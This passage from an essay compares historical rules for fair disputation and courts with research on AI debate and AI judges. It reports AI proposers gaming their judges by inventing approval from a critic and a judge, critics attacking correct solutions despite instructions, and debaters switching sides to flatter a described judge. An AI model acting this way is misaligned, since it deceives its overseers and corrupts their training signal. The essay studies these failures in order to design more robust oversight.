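Manuals turned such advice into rules. Al-Ghazzali's teacher al-Juwaynī learned to debate in Nishapur at a time of tension between two schools of law. The last chapters of his manual cover the ethics of debate, the tricks of disputants and the signs of defeat (Widigdo 2018, *Imām al-Ḥaramayn al-Juwaynī and Jadal Theory in the Eleventh Century*). A more general discipline, the *ādāb al-baḥth*, arose at the end of the thirteenth century. Miller's *Islamic Disputation Theory* traces its theory to Aristotle, but its terms and order of debate to earlier Islamic practice.

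In *The Art of Debate in Islam*, Arif (2020) translates a short manual by the Ottoman scholar and judge Taşköprüzade (d. 1561). The manual ends with nine rules of conduct. Some concern clarity. A debater should be neither too brief nor too long-winded, avoid strange or ambiguous words, keep to the subject, and not interrupt before he has understood. The others concern pressure. He should not laugh or shout, debate with people of high rank, or belittle his opponent. The Arabic of the last rule can also mean that he should not underestimate his opponent.

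Taiai and Oruç (2021), in *Uses, Motives, Functions, and Virtues of Silence in Argumentation*, explain that scholars advised silence in front of people with institutional power, because a debate there might become partisan or turn into a display of power. They report that scholars connected *munāẓara*, the Arabic word for disputation, with a root meaning "equal". On this account, the two sides should be balanced in power and position, and the seating should favour neither. The drawback is that powerful people, whose mistakes do the most harm, go uncorrected.

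Taşköprüzade's procedure also contains a rule against empty denunciation. The questioner, who attacks a claim, has three options:

1. He can challenge one premise, provided that it is not obviously true and that the two sides have not already agreed on it. He needs no reason, and the claimant must then support the premise.
2. He can say that the argument as a whole fails. He must then give a reason, for example that the same argument would also prove something false.
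3. He can argue for the opposite conclusion. He must then supply a proof of his own.

Rejecting a whole argument or its conclusion without support is *mukābara*, meaning arrogance or obstinacy, and does not count as an objection. This rule would disqualify much of what the critics in the competition mathematics runs learned to write. The judge could ignore a critic's claim that a solution was "not sufficient as a proof" if the critic gave no reason. The judge could apply the rule without solving the problem, by checking whether the critic had named a step or given a reason.

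But a trained critic would probably adapt by questioning a step at random. That is a legitimate move, and the proposer would have to answer. The dispute would then at least be about a particular step, which a weak judge can examine more easily than a whole solution.

### Equal treatment in court

Courts cannot refuse to hear powerful people, so they try to keep differences in rank from showing. In tractate Shevuot of the Babylonian Talmud, the rabbis took the command to judge one's neighbour in righteousness to mean that a court may not let one litigant sit while the other stands, or let one speak as long as he needs while telling the other to be brief. The tractate also says that a judge should not listen to one side before the other arrives. If one litigant comes in rags and the other in expensive clothes, the judges tell the rich one to dress like his opponent or to dress his opponent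 like himself.

The same passage includes a story about the reason for such rules. The scholar Rav Huna's wife had a case before Rav Naḥman, and custom required him to stand for a scholar's wife. He worried that if he stood, her opponent would be unable to present his arguments. He therefore told his attendant to make a duck fly at him as she came in, so that he would have another reason to stand.

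Rav Naḥman was concerned about the effect on the other litigant, not about his own bias. He thought a sign of favour would discourage that litigant, who might then leave out a good argument. A judge's courtesy to one side can have this effect, just as the landlord's threat can.

A letter attributed to the caliph ʿUmar contains similar advice. In it, he tells the judge Abū Mūsā al-Ashʿarī to treat people equally in his manner, his court and his judgments, so that the powerful do not hope for favour and the weak do not despair of justice. Historians have long disputed whether ʿUmar wrote it, but later Muslim jurists treated it as a model for judges.

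A judge still knows who the litigants are when they have equal seats and equal clothes. Everyone in Rav Naḥman's court would have recognized Rav Huna's wife. The rules are easy to enforce, because anyone in the room can see who is sitting and who is standing.

### The freedom rule

Pragma-dialectics, the theory behind the fallacy ratings collected by Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, treats silencing an opponent as a separate fault. Van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for a reasonable discussion. The first, the freedom rule, forbids each party to stop the other from putting forward or questioning a view. Threats, personal attacks and declaring a subject taboo all break this rule. So does an appeal to pity used to make the other side feel too guilty to object.

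This is why an insult is wrong even when nobody believes it. If the borrower calls the lender a liar and the judge ignores him, the lender may still be too upset to present her case properly. An appeal to popularity breaks a different rule, because it offers a bad reason but does not stop anyone from speaking.

The rule is easiest to enforce against open threats, which people readily recognize as unreasonable. It is harder to enforce against the landlord, whose remark about the lease could pass for ordinary information. He also made the remark before the hearing, and a rule about speeches does not cover that. The same problem arises when someone tries to influence a political assembly before it meets.

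### Confidence and authority before AI judges

An AI debater cannot evict its judge or have it fined, but it can sound certain, claim expertise, say that everyone agrees and repeatedly denounce its opponent, as the trained mathematics critics did.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on AI judges that were scoring solutions to mathematics problems. They left the mathematics unchanged but added persuasive remarks using seven techniques, including flattery and appeals to authority, majority opinion and pity. The remarks raised the scores of incorrect solutions by up to 8% on average, and combining techniques increased the effect. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion did not eliminate the effect.

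Since the mathematics was identical, the remarks must have caused the difference. The cause is harder to isolate in Shen and colleagues' result for appeals to authority, where invented facts may have contributed to the effect. But the judges here scored solutions with no opponent to object. In a debate, the other side could point out that a professor's supposed approval does not correct a wrong sum.

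A speaker's confidence can affect a judge's decision even when the speaker claims no authority. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee and colleagues added phrases expressing certainty or doubt to answers and asked AI judges to evaluate them. The wording affected all the judges, including GPT-4o, and they tended to mark down answers with such phrases, especially phrases expressing doubt. An honest debater who says "probably" when the evidence is incomplete may therefore lose to one who makes a flat assertion, and training debaters with such a judge would teach them to stop hedging.

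This is harmful if confident debaters are often wrong, and *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) gives reason to think they are. Ten models took part in 60 debates on policy questions and privately rated their chances of winning after each round. Since exactly one side can win, the ratings should have averaged 50%, but the average began at about 73% and rose to 83% by the last round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides rated their chances at 75% or more.

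The ratings were private, so the experiment does not measure how confident the speeches sounded or whether that influenced a judge. Policy questions also lack agreed answers. The experiment still suggests that models become more confident while arguing, whatever the opponent says, and that a judge should give little weight to their assurances.

One possible remedy is to make debaters state a probability and penalize them by the square of their error. A debater who claims 83% and is wrong loses 0.83², or about 0.69, while one who claims 50% loses 0.25. This rewards honest estimates if the organizers know the right answer. But if they score the estimates against the judge's verdict, a debater who knows that the judge will believe a falsehood scores best by stating it confidently.

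### Hiding names and rewriting speeches

Another approach is to keep signs of status from reaching the judge, much as the rabbis did with clothes, and the simplest way is to hide who is speaking. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried something similar in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization*, where several models answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. The models gave an answer different weight depending on whether it was their own or another model's, and they deferred too much to others far more often than they clung to their own view. Removing the labels that showed which model gave each answer reduced this bias.

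Those models were participants revising their own answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about a separate judge. Hiding names would also change little when both debaters are copies of the same model, as they often are in training. Their roles as proposer and critic would still be visible, so a judge that had learned to trust critics would continue to trust them.

A more thorough version would have another model rewrite both speeches in the same neutral style before the judge reads them. It could remove insults, boasts, needless jargon and repeated denunciations, and keep the claims and reasons. In the competition mathematics runs, this would leave almost nothing of a critique containing only harsh language. It would not change Zhou's tidy wrong answers, because their errors were in the arithmetic.

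None of these experiments tested neutral rewriting in a judged debate, so they don't show whether it makes verdicts more accurate. The studies that added persuasive language to otherwise similar arguments suggest roughly how much a perfect rewriter could undo. In the detective-story debates, the tactics moved human judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Rewriting could undo at most that much, and perhaps less, because some of the tactics involved more than style.

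A real rewriter would also make mistakes. It might strengthen a weak argument or delete a "probably" that the evidence warranted. If the lender says she thinks the borrower was away on Tuesday, and the rewriter reports that he was away on Tuesday, the judge can't tell that she was unsure. A debater in training could also learn which phrases the rewriter leaves in, because its reward would depend on both the rewriter and the judge. A good test would therefore use questions with known answers, check that the rewriting preserved each side's argument, and continue training the debaters after the rewriter was in place.

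## Hiding the judge from the debaters, and using many judges

Hiding signs of rank helps stop a judge from favouring one side, but debaters who know who the judge is can still study that person and tailor their cases to what they learn. To prevent this, organizers can keep the judge's identity secret or appoint so many different judges that no single speech suits them all.

### Sizing up the assembly

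The *Carakasaṃhitā*, the medical treatise that advises physicians to confuse weak opponents, also tells them how to decide whether to debate. According to Prets (2000), *Theories of Debate, Proof and Counter-Proof in the Early Indian Dialectical Tradition*, this advice appears in a chapter on learning and teaching that separates friendly debates from hostile ones. *Speculations in the Medical Schools*, a chapter from a history of Indian philosophy, says that in a friendly discussion nobody exploits another person's fallacies or celebrates his defeat.

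Hostile debate needs more preparation. *Charaka Samhita (English translation)* (1949) tells the physician to compare himself with his opponent in learning, experience, memory, resourcefulness and eloquence, and to look for faults such as bad temper or timidity. He must also examine the assembly that will hear the debate.

| Assembly | Caraka's advice |
|---|---|
| Hostile, whether learned or ignorant | Do not debate there with anyone |
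| Ignorant, and either friendly or impartial | Debate even without much learning, if the opponent is obscure and unpopular |
| Friendly | Debate an equal or an inferior |
| Learned and impartial | Debate, but slip away from any subject on which the opponent is stronger, without letting anyone notice |

The physician should also try to influence the assembly before the debate starts. He can get it to choose a text he knows well or a passage his opponent finds difficult. Failing that, he should make sure that his opponent's position goes against the mood of the assembly. Or he can say that he is unable to choose, and invite the assembly to set the subject and the rules as it pleases, which sounds modest and carries little risk for a speaker who already has the assembly on his side.

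In the loan case, the borrower might want a meeting of tenants to decide, since the lender owns three houses. Treating both sides with equal courtesy, as the rabbis required, would not make that meeting impartial.

### The Athenian lottery

An Athenian litigant could not know who would judge him until the day of the trial. The *Constitution of the Athenians* describes how officials filled the courts:

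1. Jurors had to be over thirty and free of debts to the state. Each had a boxwood ticket with his name and one of ten letters, which divided the jurors of his tribe into ten sections.
2. The jurors of each tribe dropped their tickets into ten chests marked with these letters. A servant shook the chests, and an archon, one of the city's chief magistrates, drew one ticket from each. The man whose ticket came out hung up the others from his chest on a bar.
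3. The archon cast brass dice to decide which jurors would serve. There was one white die for every five jurors needed, and the rest were black.
4. Each man chosen drew a counter with the letter of a court. The archon put the man's ticket in that court's chest, and an attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour, so that he could not slip into a different court.
5. A further lottery assigned magistrates to courts.
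6. In each court, the magistrate drew the names of ten jurors. One supervised the water-clock that timed the speeches, four counted the votes, and the other five handled the arrangements for pay.

The treatise explains that these steps stopped anyone from gathering jurors of his choice in one court. The text in the IntraText Library says that the Athenians also drew lots to choose the man who hung up the tickets, because a permanent official might tamper with the results.

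Private suits that came on appeal from an arbitrator went to 201 or 401 jurors, depending on the sum in dispute. Most courts had 500, and the most important public cases went to 1,000 or 1,500. Each juror voted with two brass balls, one pierced and one solid, and held them so that his fingers hid from the litigants which one he put in the urn that counted. A litigant who had bribed a juror therefore could not check the juror's vote.

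The lottery hid which jurors would hear a case, but everyone knew what Athenian citizens over thirty tended to have in common. How much a speaker can gain from an irrelevant appeal to such shared traits depends on how alike the possible judges are. Suppose that the appeal raises his log-odds by 0.35 with a receptive juror and lowers them by 0.35 with an unreceptive one. If he knows the juror, he makes the appeal only to a receptive one. If the juror is chosen by chance and half of all jurors are receptive, the appeal gains him nothing on average. If nine in ten are receptive, it still gains him 0.9 × 0.35 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.28. The lottery would have made most of Caraka's preparations useless, but a litigant could still portray his opponent as opposed to the general mood.

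### AI debaters that know what the judge believes

Irving and colleagues worried that a debater would argue for whatever its judge already believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models would choose to do so. They gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. One question is whether a scientist should continue a project after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked every question several times and then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

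They then told each model that its goal was to convince a judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. When they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own answer, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, the model often switched to the judge's side. Models rarely switched when given no description of the judge. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001).

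The prompt told the models to win, so switching may have been a sensible way to follow instructions, but a debater in training has the same goal.

The experiment can't show whether switching sides helps a model win, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character described. With this judge, models won more often when they defended their own views, so a model that switches sides may argue less persuasively. Switching would then help only if the judge's bias outweighed that loss.

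Other results from the experiment suggest that a judge's own views can strongly affect its decisions. When different debaters argued the same question before Claude 3.5 Haiku, it chose the same side in about 85% of the debates. Some of this agreement may reflect the strength of the arguments, but Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. A debater that knows such a judge and may choose its side can gain most of its advantage by picking the side the judge already favors.

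### Judges with strong beliefs of their own

When organizers assign the sides, debaters can adapt their arguments to the judge but can't change their conclusions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each participant judged whether specific claims were true, then heard either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and judged again. Participants could question the models between speeches. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

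*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), by much of the team that studied how models choose sides, reports an experiment with 507 people on ten less familiar topics in science and technology. About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger planes never existed will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each made three speeches of at most 100 words without knowing what the judge believed.

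| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Science and technology topics | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in all three groups. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for the mainstream judges but not statistically significant for the sceptics. In the science and technology experiment, the people who heard debates happened to start out much less accurate than those who heard a consultant, which left them more room to improve.

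Rahman and colleagues also show that an opponent can help a judge keep a correct initial answer. When a consultant argued against a correct initial answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies ended with the judge abandoning a correct answer, compared with 8.6% of debates.

The 2026 experiment also tested whether the correction carried over to related questions. Some participants heard a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the rate for participants who answered about the claim they had heard debated. But the confidence interval, 49% to 67%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

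### A direct test of hiding the judge

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. The debaters received a description of the judge in some debates but not in others. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the description and 77.3% when they didn't, so hiding the judge did not improve accuracy.

This was a weak test of the danger. Nobody had trained the debaters to win, and they argued for assigned sides, so they could not pick the answer the judge preferred. Both debaters also received the same description, so any tailoring may have cancelled out.

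Knowing the judge can also help an honest debater explain things. If the lender knows her judge has never used online banking, she can explain what the bank record means. If she doesn't know, she may leave the judge confused or waste time on something obvious. A compromise would be to tell debaters what the judge knows about the subject but not what the judge believes about the answer, although the two are hard to separate. For example, a judge who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is both ignorant of the subject and biased about it.

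The case for hiding the judge is stronger when debaters choose what to argue for. For example, a proposer that knew its judge's mistaken beliefs could write an answer to match them.

### Voting and discussion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares two ways for a panel to combine its judgments, by voting or by discussing the case first. In the discussions, two to four people who had read the same debate talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. For voting, the researchers combined judgments that participants had already made individually after the debate. They also tried weighting each vote by the participant's stated confidence.

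| Human panels | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains of nearly 20 points in the voting rows came mostly from the debate. The individual judgments that went into the votes were about 61% correct after the debate, so simple voting added only about one point and weighted voting about four. Weighting helped because more confident people were right more often. Those who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy.

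The results for AI judges were weaker. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could have been chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of these models already got most of the facts right before the debates, so there were fewer errors to correct.

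The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold a general belief that was either true or false. Debate now helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to follow whichever belief it had been given. The researchers had told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons. Some judges may therefore have been role-playing, so these results are a poor guide to how a model that really held a false belief would respond.

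Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly produced conformity. In panels of three, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges adopted the majority's answer, and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with a wrong answer adopted the right one only 17.7% of the time. Yet the judges with the right answer had been more confident. Panels of seven showed a similar pattern. If false positions are more persuasive in such discussions, that is evidence against the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But after the researchers accounted for confidence, the difference could have been chance (p = 0.22), and the judges with wrong answers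 may just have followed their instructions more firmly.

The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personalities, where discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of mixing personalities. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference under any method.

### Why numbers alone do not help

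The benefit of a larger panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose that each of K judges is wrong with probability e, and that r is the correlation between the errors of any two. If r is 0, one judge's mistake says nothing about whether another will make it too. If r is 1, they are always wrong together. The share of the panel that is wrong averages e, and it varies from case to case with variance:

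e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) use this formula in *SLMJURY* to explain why their AI juries gained so little. It comes from adding K individual variances and K(K − 1) covariances between pairs of judges, then dividing by K². Adding judges shrinks the individual part but not the shared part, so the variance never falls below r × e(1 − e).

In the table, each judge is wrong 30% of the time. The last column gives the number of independent judges that would have the same variance, which is K / [1 + (K − 1)r].

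| Judges (K) | Correlation (r) | Variance | Standard deviation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.042 | 20 points | 5 |
| 501 | 0 | 0.0004 | 2 points | 501 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.126 | 35 points | 1.7 |
| 501 | 0.5 | 0.105 | 32 points | 2.0 |

If each judge is wrong 30% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is wrong about 16% of the time. With 501 independent judges, a wrong majority is almost impossible, because the share in error would have to be nearly ten standard deviations above 30% to pass 50%. But if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 501 judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding 496 judges to the first five improves almost nothing.

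Discussion can make judges' errors more correlated, since judges who talk to one another may end up making the same mistake. This is one reason to collect votes before any discussion.

The formula describes only how far a panel strays from its average error. A bias shared by all the judges raises that average, and adding judges does not reduce it. A large panel can even make the result worse, because a small shift in individual verdicts can produce a much larger shift in majority verdicts. In the detective-story debates, the tactics moved human verdicts by 8.6 points. Suppose that 501 independent jurors are each right 55% of the time, so that their majority is right about 99% of the time. If a tactic lowers each juror's chance of being right by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority is right only about 5% of the time.

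### How independent AI judges are

Repeated verdicts from one model are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by asking the same model to judge a pair of answers several times, with some randomness in its output. On a test designed to mislead judges, the correlations between a jury's errors ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and from 0.664 to 0.706 for models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer. By the formula, five votes from the MiniMax model with the lowest correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and five from a Qwen3 model to about one.

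Predictions of the juries' accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on the misleading test and 9.3 on a more ordinary one. When Yang and colleagues allowed for the measured correlation, the errors fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Juries that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independence would predict.

Laddha and colleagues found a similar limit with different models. They tested all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best of 16 small AI judges. The judges decided whether solutions were correct by comparing them with a reference answer. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Most of the remaining errors were ones the leading judges shared. However, a judge with a reference answer has little need to rely on impressions, so this result is weaker evidence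 of how juries would handle persuasive speeches.

These results affect how to interpret the rewards in the debates of Kenton and colleagues, who sampled their judge's verdict eight times. If those votes were as correlated as the votes of the Qwen3 juries, all eight together gave little more information about which side was right than one vote would have. A debater's habit that swayed the judge would also have swayed all eight votes.

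According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues had argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce judge hacking, but that a majority vote would preserve any bias its members shared. The experiments with AI panels fit this prediction, since voting kept the error when most copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had the same false belief.

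### Learning a judge by trial and error

In AI debate, hiding a description of the judge does little to prevent debaters from playing to the judge if the same judge decides every debate in training. A debater can adapt to that judge without learning its identity, as the critics in the competition mathematics runs did.

A researcher would need roughly 530 debates with a tactic and 530 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that it exploits a weakness and raises the chance of winning from 50% to 58.6%. A training run with 500 debates per step would produce that many in about two steps. Reinforcement learning does not run formal tests, and the tactic must first appear by chance, but a long run produces far more evidence than this.

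Following the Athenian method, one could draw a new judge for each debate from a varied pool. If only one judge in ten has the weakness, the tactic's average gain falls to a tenth. Detecting that gain takes a hundred times as many debates, about 53,000 of each kind, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gain. The debater also has less reason to use the tactic, and none if other judges' dislike of it cancels the gain.

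This works only if the debater can't tell which judge it is facing. If judges ask questions, as the human judges did in the COVID-19 experiment, the debater may recognize them from their questions. It could then learn a different approach for each judge.

Drawing judges at random also can't protect against weaknesses that the whole pool shares, and training would push debaters to exploit those weaknesses. They may be common, since Zhou's tidy wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families.

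An organizer could choose judges whose errors overlap as little as possible, but Laddha and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong. The organizer can find this out before training starts by testing the judges on questions with known answers. The organizer would have to repeat the test during training, because judges that make different mistakes on ordinary arguments may all make the same mistake once a debater has learned to exploit it.

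## Limits on length, speaking order and the last word

Every judge has limited attention, so choosing judges by lot doesn't protect against a speaker who wears them out. In the loan case, the borrower might read aloud two years of bank statements, and the judge might miss the one week that matters. In response, courts and AI researchers have both limited how much each side can say and fixed the order of speaking, regardless of what the speeches contain.

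### The water clock

Athenian courts timed speeches by letting water run out of a jar. In private suits, the amount of water each side received depended on the sum in dispute, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians* (translated by Frederic Kenyon as Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*). The courts measured the water in *choes*, each a little over three litres.

| Private suit | First speech | Second speech |
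|---|---|---|
| More than 5,000 drachmas | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 drachmas | 7 | 2 |
| Less than 1,000 drachmas | 5 | 2 |
| Arbitration between rival claimants | 6 | None |

A clay water clock from the Athenian marketplace holds two of these measures and empties in about six minutes. At that rate, the longest first speech lasted about half an hour. If the court then had to set damages, Aristotle says each party got another half measure to argue about them.

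In private suits, the official in charge of the water clock stopped it while the clerk read out a law, resolution, treaty or affidavit, so litigants lost no speaking time by presenting documents. In cases that could end in death, exile, imprisonment or confiscation, both sides got the same amount of water and it ran without a break, so reading documents used up speaking time.

The official who timed the speeches was chosen by lot and needed no legal knowledge. He only had to see when the water jar was empty, which litigants could not dispute as they could the relevance of a remark.

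A time limit can also reduce playing to the judge indirectly. In the earlier example, a debater with twenty hours to prepare spent two on evidence and eighteen on the judge, because he found the best evidence first. With three hours, he would spend two on evidence and one on the judge. This works only if the debater has good evidence to find. If the borrower's most effective material is his mother's illness, he will still include it in a shorter speech.

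### Length, speed and anger

In *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle advises questioners on how to keep an opponent from noticing what they are doing. They can argue at length, because it is difficult to keep several things in view at once, and quickly, because people who have fallen behind look ahead less. They can make the opponent angry, for example by openly trying to cheat, since agitated people are less able to protect themselves. They can also alternate between two lines of argument, so that the opponent has to guard against both.

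Another of Aristotle's tricks relies on memory. The questioner gets the answerer to grant several particular cases, then proceeds as though the answerer had also granted the general rule, which was never asked about. Suppose the lender agrees that her neighbour repaid earlier loans in March, April and June. The neighbour then argues from the premise that he always repays. Aristotle says that answerers and the audience sometimes believe the rule was conceded, because they remember the examples and assume they had a purpose.

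A limit on length makes a missing step in an argument easier to spot, but a time limit encourages speakers to hurry, which is another method Aristotle describes. A word limit removes that incentive. Neither limit does much to stop speakers from provoking anger, since an insult takes only a few words.

### Pompey's law

In January 52 BC, followers of the Roman politician Milo killed his rival Clodius, and a crowd burned down the senate-house with Clodius's body inside. Pompey became sole consul and passed special laws on violence and bribery. According to Asconius's *Commentary on Cicero's Pro Milone*, these laws required the court to hear the witnesses first, then gave the accuser two hours to speak and the defendant three, with both speeches on the same day.

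The historian Cassius Dio adds that Pompey limited the number of advocates so that they would not confuse the jurors. Dio also says that Pompey ended the use of character witnesses, because praise from credible people had saved many defendants from justice. These two provisions are less certain, since Keeline's edition of Cicero's speech for Milo, *Pro Milone*, treats Asconius as the main source and Dio as one of several sources of varying credibility.

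At Milo's trial, three prosecutors shared their two hours, and Cicero spoke alone for the defence. The prosecutors said that Milo had ambushed Clodius, and Cicero said the reverse. The time limit did not make either side honest. Asconius believed neither account. He thought the two parties had met by accident and that their slaves had started the fight.

But the jurors had already heard three days of testimony, and Asconius thinks they grasped the main facts, which were that Clodius was first wounded without Milo's knowledge and that Milo then ordered his men to kill him. The jurors convicted Milo by 38 votes to 13. The trial is a poor test of the law, because Clodius's supporters terrified one of Milo's advocates on the first day and booed Cicero on the last. Cicero had his three hours but spoke without his usual confidence.

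Tacitus, in *A dialogue on oratory*, has a speaker recall when advocates set their own limits and could adjourn freely. Pompey, the speaker says, "put a bridle, so to say, on eloquence". The speaker concedes that the later procedure is "more favourable to truth", but complains that the old courts trained better orators. The loss he describes fell more on the profession than on its clients.

The ban on character witnesses was harder to enforce than the limit on speaking time. Pompey himself sent the court a pamphlet praising his ally Plancus, who was on trial over the burning of the senate-house. Dio reports that Cato, a prospective juror, refused to let Pompey undermine his own law, and that Plancus then used his right to reject Cato from the jury. Plancus lost the case even without Cato on the jury.

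### Training a proposer with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind put a word limit on their critic and measured how debate affected both the proposer and the judge. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model played proposer and critic with different instructions, and could reason privately before writing. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about two-thirds of the problems. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

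For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another directly on the answer key. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure results.

To track the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the key. Let TP be the number of correct solutions it accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the correct ones it rejects. Then:

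MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The invented judges below each see 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 63 | 24 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Too trusting of the proposer | 70 | 3 | 73% | 0.27 |
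| Too trusting of the critic | 10 | 30 | 40% | 0.22 |

The trusting judge in the second row still has tolerable accuracy because most solutions are correct. Its MCC shows that its approval is a poor guide to whether a solution is right. A falling MCC can therefore reveal judge hacking by either side.

With no critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer learned to include remarks written as though the critic or the judge had already approved its solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

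In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile in order, and a secretary types from the top. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive partway through the afternoon. The proposer also made up comments from a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the answer.

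When the critic was limited to between 50 and 150 words, the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key: (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45. The gain is only two points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. They care more about accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

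### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, a critic with no word limit won almost every debate. The proposer's accuracy also collapsed, according to a plain-language post by Kenton and colleagues. The critiques had grown much longer, and the judge preferred longer text.

Longer speeches could help a critic defeat a correct solution by leaving room for more false objections. Suppose the judge wrongly believes one false objection in ten, makes these mistakes independently, and rejects a solution after believing a single objection. A critic with three false objections then defeats a correct solution 27% of the time, because 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. With five objections the figure is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. A word limit restricts how many objections the critic can make.

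Kenton and colleagues probably needed the deduction from the critic's reward as well as the written instruction to enforce the limit, because training overrode other instructions. A critic told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway. In another experiment, a proposer told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems correctly, because correct solutions won more often.

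The size of the deduction matters too. Each of the judge's eight votes is worth 0.125. With a deduction of 0.002 per extra word, a critic could exceed the limit by 50 words, lose 0.10, and still gain overall by winning one extra vote. At 0.005 per word, the critic would lose 0.25 and would need more than two extra votes to gain overall.

The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution. Unlike the Athenian water clock, which gave litigants equal time, this limit handicapped the side that had the advantage.

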